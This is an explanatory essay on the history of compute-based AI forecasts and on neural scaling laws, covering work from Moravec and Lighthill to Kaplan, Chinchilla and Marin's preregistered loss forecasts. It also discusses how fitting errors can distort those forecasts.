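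In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. He then extended a century-long curve of computing power per dollar, as Moravec had. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* used similar reasoning to argue that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

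| Forecast | Operations per second for one brain | Price and date |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10¹² | $1 million by 1986 |
| Solomonoff, 1985 | not given | $10,000 by 2025 |
| Moravec, *Mind Children*, 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 by 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 in the 2020s |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 by about 2020 |

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power rose tenfold in each version, but his 1998 hardware forecast was fairly accurate. Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card, released in 2022 for $1,599, performed about 83 trillion floating-point operations a second, close to his figure of 10¹⁴. Graphics cards reach such speeds only on work that can be split into many parallel parts, but most of the work in neural networks is of this kind. Six of these cards, costing about $10,000, would meet Solomonoff's forecast if Moravec's estimate of the brain was right, but would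 fall far short if Kurzweil's was. Kurzweil's date of 2020 was too early, since graphics cards that year were more than a hundred times too slow for the price.

Kurzweil's forecast of AI ability has held up better than his forecast of hardware. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person in conversation, by 2029. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, judges talked to a person and a machine for five minutes and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. This test is much easier than the two-hour interviews on which Kurzweil has bet money. But machines came this close even though no $1,000 computer had the power he thought necessary, so the result lends little support to his method.

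### The combinatorial explosion

Some critics argued that more compute would achieve very little. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, to review AI. The *Lighthill Report* (1973) blamed much of the field's disappointment on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

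The value of searching further ahead depends on the problem. In both theorem proving and chess, the number of possibilities grows exponentially with depth. If a program has ten options at every step, a computer a million times faster can look only six steps further ahead. That is nearly useless if the proof is thirty steps away. In chess, however, looking even one ply (one player's move) further won games, and programs reached the world championship largely by searching faster.

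Lighthill described the chess programs of his day as no better than experienced amateurs and credited what success they had to the human knowledge in their evaluation functions. McCarthy replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and that heuristics, or rules of thumb, were meant to reduce it. But he too underestimated plain search. He thought master-level chess would probably have to wait for programs that could handle general patterns of pieces, whereas Thompson's Belle became a master in 1983 by searching fast.

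Lighthill was also wrong about learning. He thought speech recognisers that learned from successive speakers were feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Twenty years later, according to Moravec, Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II recognised several thousand words from any English speaker. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with 100 MIPS of special circuitry, and had learned from hundreds of hours of recorded speech. But Lighthill was more accurate than the optimists about timing. He reported a general view that no broad system able to learn over a large body of knowledge would appear in the twentieth century, and none did.

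### Knowledge instead of search

Doug Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum (1987) offered an alternative to compute in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. They argued that a program performs well mainly because of the specific knowledge it has about its task. Their best example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one chemical formula, geometry alone allowed 42,867,912 structures. The ordinary rules of chemical bonding cut these to 14,715,814, and further chemistry and rules for reading mass spectra cut them to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left one.

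Getting the same saving from hardware would take a computer 43 million times faster, or about 25 doublings in speed. The example somewhat overstates the benefit of knowledge, because the last step also used new measurements of the molecule. Lenat and Feigenbaum added that faster hardware only divides the search time by a constant, while knowledge may slow the exponential growth of that time. They conceded that enough speed could solve a task with a fixed target, such as beating all humans at chess.

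Lenat's view also came from experience with his earlier program Eurisko, which was designed to discover new concepts and rules of thumb. Eurisko ran for several thousand hours of processor time. Lenat had expected computing time to be its ultimate limit, but concluded that it had too little knowledge about the world to keep learning.

His remedy was Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. The paper estimated that this would take under a million entries, about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. Cyc would then know enough to learn more by reading, and after roughly another decade it would have knowledge of human breadth and depth. Liu's *Cyc* puts the actual figures at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years, $200 million and 40 years, with no evidence of general intelligence at the end. Because the project was secretive, outsiders can't easily tell how much the idea itself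 contributed to the failure. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's approach may not have spread because the project was closed.

Speed did turn out to matter for Cyc. Lenat and Marcus (2023) acknowledge in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* that reasoning in a logic rich enough to express anything in English "runs much too slowly", although they say there were ways round this in Cyc. Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that capable systems need an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong that people had to write a large part of it by hand before learning could supply the rest. Language models acquire most of their knowledge by predicting text, which takes a great deal of compute.

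### The first learning curves

None of these arguments included a measured relation between resources and performance for systems that learn. Corinna Cortes, Lawrence Jackel and colleagues at Bell Labs had one by 1993, in *Learning Curves*. They wanted to know which of several classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, deserved a long training run on a large data set. They proposed that with n training examples, the error rates on new examples and on the training examples are

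E_test = a + b/n^α

E_train = a − b/n^α

As the number of training examples, n, grows, the error rate on those examples rises and the error rate on new ones falls, and both approach the same limit, a. Their average is a at every size, and their difference is 2b/n^α, a power law. A few runs on small training sets are therefore enough to estimate a, b and α and predict the error with the full set. Cortes and colleagues used the method on handwritten digits and correctly predicted which of two neural networks would do better with the full training set.

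This was a quantitative law that could be used to make predictions at larger scales. But it covered only the returns to data for one classifier, and it gave no way to predict a or α for a network ten times the size.

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft trained programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "principal" and "principle", from the words around them. Well-edited text already contains the correct answers, so they could train on a billion words when a million was more usual. They tested four learning methods, and the accuracy of each rose by a roughly constant amount whenever the data grew by a constant factor. None had levelled off at a billion words. Some methods that did poorly on small collections overtook others on large ones, so researchers who tested only on small collections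 could pick the wrong method.

Banko and Brill suggested that researchers put more effort into collecting data and less into comparing methods on small datasets. But they had tested only one narrow task, and the logarithmic rise in accuracy had to level off eventually.

### Two attempts to measure the returns

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published two reports on the returns to research and computing. In one, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace collected records of progress in logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, scheduling and similar optimisation, and machine learning. She estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Progress was mostly incremental and looked fairly smooth over several years. Her evidence came from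 historical records, which were often noisy, rather than controlled tests of extra compute.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* asked how much more capable an AI would become by using its abilities to improve itself. Yudkowsky inferred, partly from human evolution, that the returns had not fallen steeply. Human brains are only three to four times as large as those of chimpanzees, and natural selection did not seem to take longer and longer to produce each further gain in intelligence. But brain structure and culture changed along with brain size, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of more computation. He presented the report largely as a research proposal, and it gives no curve that could have been used to forecast the performance of a larger AI system.

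### The bitter lesson

By 2019 deep learning had given Moravec's side much better evidence. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that can use more computation, such as search and learning, eventually win by a large margin. In his account, researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then stalls, and someone else overtakes them with a simpler method and far more compute. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

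The robotics researcher Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the networks that had come to dominate image recognition relied on convolution, a human idea that lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People had also designed the networks and labelled the training images. In his view human ingenuity had moved into this work, and a fair comparison would count that effort along with the computing. He added that chips were no longer improving as fast as before.

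*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google, tested a network without most of convolution's built-in structure. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images and better when trained on 300 million. This fits Sutton's pattern, though the network was also a human design. Brooks's point about cost stands, because a method can perform best at large scale and still be too expensive for most purposes.

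Sutton's essay gives a reason to prefer methods that improve with compute, but no formula for how much ten times the compute would improve them. Moravec matched machines to brains of equal computing power, which let him estimate when machines would reach a given level of ability, but not how ability would rise with compute before then. Before deep learning, only people with narrower aims, such as Thompson in chess and Cortes in digit recognition, could predict numerical results from smaller tests.

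## How regular are the returns when neural networks are trained?

Cortes and her colleagues had found in 1993 that the error of a small digit recogniser falls towards a floor as a power law in the number of training examples. Deep networks turned out to have learning curves of much the same shape. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, showed this at the Chinese company Baidu, using about 50 years of graphics-processor time. They trained networks on four kinds of task, roughly doubling the training data at each step and searching for the model size that suited the new amount. Error fell as a power law on all four, but at very different speeds:

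| Task and measure | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting words (loss) | 0.066 | 39,000 times as much |
| Translation (wrong tokens) | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Speech recognition (wrong characters) | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Image recognition (right label not in five guesses) | 0.488 | 4 times |

Most earlier theory predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain why theirs were smaller. The exponent also depended on how they measured error. For the same image networks, it dropped from 0.488 to 0.309 when only the first guess counted.

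The type of network mattered less. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost exactly the same exponent. For predicting characters, a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network during training) lowered the loss by about 5% at every data size but hardly changed the exponent. Many researchers concluded that better methods change the constant in the power law but not the exponent.

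### Model size and compute

*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) varied both the amount of data and the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues then added compute in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in FLOP. The loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), D^(−0.095) or C^(−0.050) when the other two quantities did not limit performance. The relation between loss and compute held while compute grew by a factor of 100 million.

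The network's shape hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters.

Compute follows from the other two quantities. For each token, a transformer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, so the total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

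C ≈ 6ND

A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, the model should be more than five times as large but train on less than twice as many tokens. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this seems to contradict their exponents, since loss falls faster with data than with size. Kaplan and colleagues favored size because a larger model learns more from each token and so needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss.

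### The floor under the loss

Under a pure power law, the loss would approach zero with enough compute. That is impossible for text, because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty whether "I really like" will continue with "chocolate" or "dogs". Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves had to flatten eventually, but saw no sign of it.

The flattening also appeared with other kinds of data. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained transformers to predict images, videos and the answers to mathematics problems piece by piece. The loss curves bent as they approached a floor, but became straight on logarithmic axes once the researchers subtracted the floor. They called the floor the irreducible loss and the rest the reducible loss.

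For images of 8 by 8 pixels, models with about a billion parameters came within a few units of a floor of 602 units per image. The fitted curves imply that getting within one unit would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP at that resolution and about 2 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP at 32 by 32 pixels. The curves are equally smooth at both resolutions, but the second figure is far beyond the capacity of any existing computer.

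When Henighan and colleagues retrained the image models to name what a picture showed, larger models kept doing better, even at sizes where prediction loss was near its floor and had nearly stopped falling. The loss on individual images also declined smoothly with model size in almost every case. This is compatible with the abrupt changes that other researchers saw on individual text examples, because those happened during the training of one model, not across models of different sizes.

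### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, kept the power laws and the floor but overturned the advice about size. At DeepMind they trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss and E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling N cuts the second term by 21%, and doubling D cuts the third by 18%.

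DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters but had trained on only 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues spent about the same compute on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives these losses:

| Model | Floor | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
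| Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

For Chinchilla, N^0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 divided by that is 0.083. The corresponding data term, with D^0.28 at about 2,520, is 0.163. Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.03, but the additional text lowers it by nearly 0.09.

Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, since Chinchilla also used a better optimiser and a slightly different mixture of text. But in a separate test at 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 2.80 billion parameters also beat a larger one with 4.74 billion, which is close to the size that Kaplan and colleagues would have recommended.

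Hoffmann and colleagues traced part of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and much of the improvement comes near the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and taken the losses of shorter runs from partway through it, before the learning rate had fully fallen. This made training on few tokens look worse than it was. The error was largest for the smallest budgets, so the best model size appeared to grow faster with compute than it really did.

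### The best division of compute

The formula and C = 6ND together determine the best split. Replacing D with C/(6N) gives

L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the second term and raises the third. The loss is lowest where its derivative with respect to N is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss by exactly as much as the matching 1% cut in data raises it. Solving for N and D gives

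N = G(C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G)(C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). With the published exponents, N grows as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Two other methods that Hoffmann and colleagues tried put both exponents close to 0.5, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

At the best split the two reducible terms stay in a fixed ratio, so both shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)) = C^(−0.154)

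Since 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70, each tenfold rise in compute cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. Halving that loss takes about 90 times as much compute.

The total loss falls by a smaller percentage, which shrinks as compute grows. Under the formula, a tenfold increase in compute from 10¹⁹ FLOP would reduce the total loss by 13%, close to the 11% that follows from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. The same increase from Chinchilla's budget would reduce the loss by less than 4%, from 1.93 to 1.86. Kaplan and colleagues worked mostly with small models, whose losses were so far above the floor that a law without a floor fitted well.

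The published constants were wrong. They imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla was trained on 20, and the other two methods also gave about 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which imply about 20 tokens per parameter and a 34% cut in reducible loss for each tenfold rise in compute.

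Later experiments support equal growth in parameters and training tokens more strongly than any particular ratio between them. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) found about 20 tokens per parameter nearly optimal on a different collection of text. But Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, found that the best ratio for their standard transformers was about 5 and did not drift as compute grew. These ratios also leave out the cost of using the model, so a developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it is cheaper to run.

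### What has to stay the same

The loss formula describes models that differ only in size and amount of data. All its constants depend partly on the mix of training text, and a new architecture can also shift the curve.

Other training settings must change with size, and wrong settings can look like a failure of the scaling law. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that the detail a model learns depends on its capacity, on how well signals pass through it numerically, and on how cleanly the optimiser can separate signal from noise. When Hestness and colleagues' language models began to fall short of the power law on larger datasets, adjusting the learning rate and the number of examples per update closed much of the gap. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance dropped noticeably when they planned the learning-rate schedule for a run more than 25% longer than the actual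 one.

This makes the regularity partly a result of careful tuning. Hestness and colleagues even suggested using the expected line to detect mistakes. That carries some risk of circularity, because if researchers keep tuning a model until it reaches the line, its fit is weaker evidence for the power law. Still, their tuned models settled at or just above the line. If the power law only reflected how much tuning they did, some of the extra tuning should have taken models well below it.

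### When fresh text runs out

Increasing model size and training data at the same rate requires enormous amounts of text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with one trillion parameters should train on 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Their formula assumes that nearly all of this text is new to the model. Bengio and colleagues list a shortage of data among the bottlenecks that could slow AI progress before 2030.

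Developers can train on the same text more than once, and each complete pass is called an epoch. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) replaces D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data

D′ = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15. Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and sixteen are worth about 10.5. However many times the model reads the text, the total value never exceeds 16 times U.

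This formula underestimates the loss when text is repeated many times. The loss it predicts can level off but never rise, whereas the loss of models trained for 44 epochs rose partway through training. These models were overfitting, which means learning details of the training text that do not help with new text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes this with two power laws, one for the falling loss on the training text and one for the growing gap between the training loss and the loss on new text. Their sum, which is the loss on new text, falls at first and then rises.

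*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) instead counts repeated tokens as new data in the Chinchilla formula and adds a penalty for overfitting. The penalty rises with each repetition, and doubling the model's size relative to its unique data more than doubles it. With too little text, a larger model may therefore do worse than a smaller one despite using more compute.

The gain from repeated text also depends on the method. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten epochs on 100 million tokens. In some of the models, each token went through the same middle layers several times, which uses more compute without adding parameters that could overfit. The best number of passes rose from about one at the smallest budget to about seven at the largest, and reaching the same loss this way took 2.2 times less compute than enlarging the model. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive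 in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports an advantage for diffusion models, which learn to fill in missing tokens instead of predicting the next one.

Repetition is less of a problem in fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses much smaller datasets. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), many passes over a small set of worked solutions improved reasoning more than one pass over a larger set when the number of updates was the same.

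### Why a power law?

One explanation starts from the structure of the data. A photograph of a face may have a million pixels, but faces vary in far fewer independent ways, such as pose, lighting and the shape of the nose. The photographs therefore lie near a surface, or manifold, of relatively low dimension d within the space of all possible images. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020), Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that a network divides this surface into small patches and learns a simple approximation on each.

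Suppose the number of patches is proportional to the number of parameters, N. In one dimension, doubling the number of patches halves their width. In d dimensions, halving the width takes 2^d times as many patches, so the width is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network draws a straight line or flat plane across each patch, its error is proportional to the width squared. The reducible loss is roughly proportional to the square of that error, and therefore to the fourth power of the width:

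L − E ∝ N^(−4/d)

More complicated data have a larger d and so a smaller exponent. Henighan and colleagues' results for images fit this pattern, since the exponent for model size fell from 0.24 at 8 by 8 pixels to 0.13 at 32 by 32. The theory also explains why different networks trained on the same data might share an exponent.

The theory is much less successful at predicting the exponent for text. Kaplan and colleagues' value of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, while Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.34 would imply about 12. Much of this difference comes from whether the fitted law includes a floor, so the exponent is a poor measure of the dimension of language. As *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) notes, theories of this kind explain the power law but not why error levels off. This theory also doesn't predict how large A should be.

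A rival explanation is based on the network instead of the data. Yizhou Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that language models have to represent many more features than their layers have dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. This interference adds a loss proportional to 1/width, and the averaging of errors across layers adds one proportional to 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, grows roughly as width squared times depth, so if width and depth grow in proportion, both losses are proportional to N^(−1/3), close to Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34. But this account doesn't by itself explain why the exponent for images changes with resolution.

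### Curves that bend

The power law covers only part of most learning curves. Hestness and colleagues' image networks did no better than guessing until they had about 25 examples of each kind of object. At the other end of the curve, a speech recogniser with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, while one with 6 million kept improving until about 860 hours. Kaplan and colleagues' curve had a lump where the best network changed from one layer to two. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the curve of lowest loss against compute bent slightly, so lines fitted to small, medium and large budgets had different slopes.

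Ethan Caballero and colleagues (2022) proposed a formula for such curves in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*. With one bend, it is

L = E + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/k)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is compute, data or model size, b sets the scale, and k is the point where the curve bends. Well below k, the expression in brackets is close to 1 and the exponent is c₀. Well above k, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The constant f controls how gradual the change is.

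This formula can describe many shapes that a single power law cannot, but it is harder to use for prediction. It has six constants to fit, compared with three for a simple power law with a floor, and each further bend adds three more. If every measurement lies well below k, almost any values of k and c₁ fit equally well, so results that follow a smooth curve at small scale can still bend later.

### Changing the exponent

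Methods can also change the slope, contrary to the rule that many researchers drew from Hestness and colleagues. Kaplan and colleagues had already found that transformers improved faster with size than LSTMs, an older design, because they made better use of words far back in the text.

A better constant and a better exponent can be compared by their compute multiplier, which is how many times more compute an older method would need to match a new one. A better constant gives the same multiplier at every scale. For example, Chen and colleagues cite a gain in compute efficiency of about 40% across scales for an optimiser called Muon. With a better exponent, the multiplier grows with scale.

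Chen and colleagues found that the multipliers for two changes to the transformer grew with compute. The first change rescales the signal between blocks of layers and adds back an earlier version of it, which makes the deeper layers more useful. Its multiplier rose from 1.12 at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.25 at 10²⁰. The second does the same, but also starts training with a shallower network and deepens it partway through by copying its middle layers. Its multiplier rose from 1.30 to 1.55 over the same range.

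The multiplier's rise from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute implies an exponent only about 4% larger, but the advantage keeps growing with compute. Chen and colleagues project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a larger run with 7.4 billion parameters had a slightly lower loss than predicted. They could easily have missed the effect, because the first change no longer improved the exponent when they reused the standard transformer's settings instead of tuning new ones.

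The 7.4-billion-parameter model used about a twentieth of the compute of a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and matched its estimated benchmark score. The new design can explain only a small part of that gain, since a standard transformer needed 1.8 times as much compute to match it at that scale. Most of the rest probably came from better training text and other improvements made since 2020.

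## How are scaling laws tested, and how do the tests go wrong?

Researchers had measured most of the losses in the last section before they chose a formula to describe them. A close fit to known results is weak evidence that a formula can predict new ones, as the tripling rule for the invented chess program showed.

In a proper test, researchers train a series of small models with one recipe, fit a curve to their final losses, and use the curve to predict the loss of a much larger model. They publish the prediction, then train the large model with the same recipe and compare its final loss with the prediction.

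A small percentage error in a loss forecast can correspond to a large difference in compute, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, a well-balanced model trained with 10²³ FLOP has a loss of about 2.03, of which only 0.21 is reducible. Lowering the total loss by 1% from there takes about 75% more compute, and lowering it by 0.2% takes about 11% more.

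### Forecasts of large runs

The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on a private collection of computer code. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the method, a power law with a floor fitted to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without looking at any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate. But it published the forecast together with the result, so outsiders had to trust the company about the timing and might never have heard of a forecast that failed.

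Marin, an open project, publishes its forecasts before it trains the models. For its Delphi series, it fitted a law to small models and predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model trained with 10²³ FLOP. Marin's *About Delphi* reports an error of under 0.2%, although the forecast used 300 times less compute than the run. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a 300-fold increase to 10²³ FLOP should lower the loss from about 2.41 to 2.03. The forecast was very good, because an error of 0.2% is about 1% of that fall.

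The project then tried mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for any one token. The run's actual loss was lower, and *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) puts the forecast error at under 1%. A second run using a similar amount of compute also finished within 1% of its target, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026).

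Marin's largest run is a less clean test, because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. The run began in August 2026, with 535 billion parameters and a public forecast of the model's loss on Paloma, a benchmark that uses a fixed set of texts. The forecast was based on runs 300 times smaller. Because of the planned improvements, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it a lower bound on performance. The team changed the mix of training text partway through, and the run finished on 5 November. If a model beats a forecast of this kind, the law may have been accurate and the changes helpful, or the law may have been too pessimistic, so only a worse result than predicted would clearly count against the law.

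Chen and colleagues extended their law a much shorter distance, to a 7.4-billion-parameter model trained with eight times the compute of their largest fitted model. The model did better than predicted, with a loss 0.03 lower. If their curve is about as steep as Chinchilla's, that difference is equivalent to roughly 40% more compute, which is a large error for such a short extrapolation. They trained only their new design at this size, so their estimate that a standard transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute to match it still depends on an extrapolated curve for the standard design.

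Successful forecasts also come from recipes that developers chose partly because they are predictable. Dial writes that the Marin team would have needed a bigger advantage to justify a design much different from its earlier ones, because it would have lost its evidence of stability. In one small test, raising a single learning rate by 20% increased the largest spike in the training updates from about 6 times the usual size to about 60 times, so the team changed the recipe to remove the problem. Hall says the team more or less guessed the settings for Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model. That model had sudden jumps in loss and needed changes partway through training. Part of the regularity therefore comes from careful tuning, as it did in Hestness and colleagues' experiments.

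### Why two teams gave different advice

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.50. With a thousand times the compute, the best model would be 155 times as large under the first exponent and 32 times as large under the second.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap to Kaplan and colleagues leaving the embedding table out of their parameter count. This table, the first part of a language model, holds a list of numbers for every token in the model's vocabulary. Leaving it out hardly matters in a large model, but in a small one the table can hold most of the parameters.

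A network with 4 layers, a width of 128 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has about 0.8 million parameters in its layers and 6.4 million in its embedding table. A network with the same vocabulary, 24 layers and a width of 1,024 has 302 million in its layers and 51 million in its table. The second network is 384 times as large as the first without the tables, but only 49 times as large with them. Leaving out the tables therefore makes the best model size seem to grow too fast as computing power increases. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with Kaplan's way of counting and his small models, they got an exponent close to his.

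Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two collections of text and then made three corrections. They counted the computation used by the network's last layer, which Kaplan and colleagues had ignored. They shortened the warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, because it had taken up too much of the smallest runs. They also tuned the optimiser separately for each model size. After these corrections, the result agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

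Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the learning-rate schedule, but Porian and colleagues found that a carefully matched decay of the learning rate was not essential. 新智元's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* reports that in 2026 Diogo Almeida, who had worked on large models at OpenAI, also blamed the schedule, along with the use of the same amount of text for every model. Progress flattens as the learning rate falls towards zero, which can make it look as though a model has nothing left to learn from more data. More than one of these explanations could be right, since several mistakes can push an exponent in the same direction.

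Checking a forecast of loss would not have exposed the bad advice. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and its loss stayed close to the curve that Kaplan and colleagues' work predicted. The curve described models built this way fairly well. To find out whether another way was better, researchers had to train a model differently with the same compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues did when they compared Chinchilla with Gopher.

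### Small errors, long extrapolations

Hoffmann and colleagues reported implausibly narrow confidence intervals for the constants in the Chinchilla scaling law. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals so narrow would require hundreds of thousands of training runs, but the Chinchilla study had about 400. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so 400,000 runs would give intervals only about 32 times narrower than 400 runs do.

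The intervals were probably narrow because the fitting program stopped too early, which also made the constants wrong. A fitting program stops when further steps bring too little improvement. According to 新智元, this one averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, so each improvement looked hundreds of times smaller. A search that stops near its starting point gives much the same answer for any sample of the data, which would make the intervals look narrow.

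Even a correct fitting program can't produce a reliable scaling law from a few noisy runs. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) includes a toy simulation in its discussion of how tricky these fits are in practice. A made-up case with only three runs can show the difficulty.

Suppose the true floor is 1.80 and the reducible loss is 1.00 at some small budget, shrinking by 34% with every tenfold increase in compute. Runs with 1, 10 and 100 times that budget should then end with losses of 2.800, 2.460 and 2.236. The loss falls by 0.340 and then by 0.224, so the second fall is 0.66 times the first. If later falls keep shrinking at that rate, they all add up to

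0.340 / (1 − 0.66) = 1.00

and the floor must be 2.80 − 1.00 = 1.80, which is correct. Now suppose that the third measurement is off by 0.01, or less than half a percent. The last two columns give the forecasts for runs with 10 and 10,000 times the compute of the third one.

| Third loss | Fitted floor | Forecast at 10 times | Forecast at 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 too high | 1.88 | 2.11 | 1.94 |
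| exact | 1.80 | 2.09 | 1.88 |
| 0.01 too low | 1.71 | 2.06 | 1.82 |
| exact, no floor in the formula | none | 2.03 | 1.52 |

The small difference between the forecasts of 1.82 and 1.88 matters, because someone who planned a run expecting it to reach 1.82 would need more than a thousand times the planned compute to get there.

The last row fits a pure power law, like Kaplan and colleagues', to the second and third runs and extends it. Its loss prediction is less than 3% too low at ten times the compute, but at ten thousand times it predicts a loss that no amount of compute could reach. A commenter on *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* recalls that people noticed soon after Chinchilla that its law and Kaplan's "extrapolate very differently".

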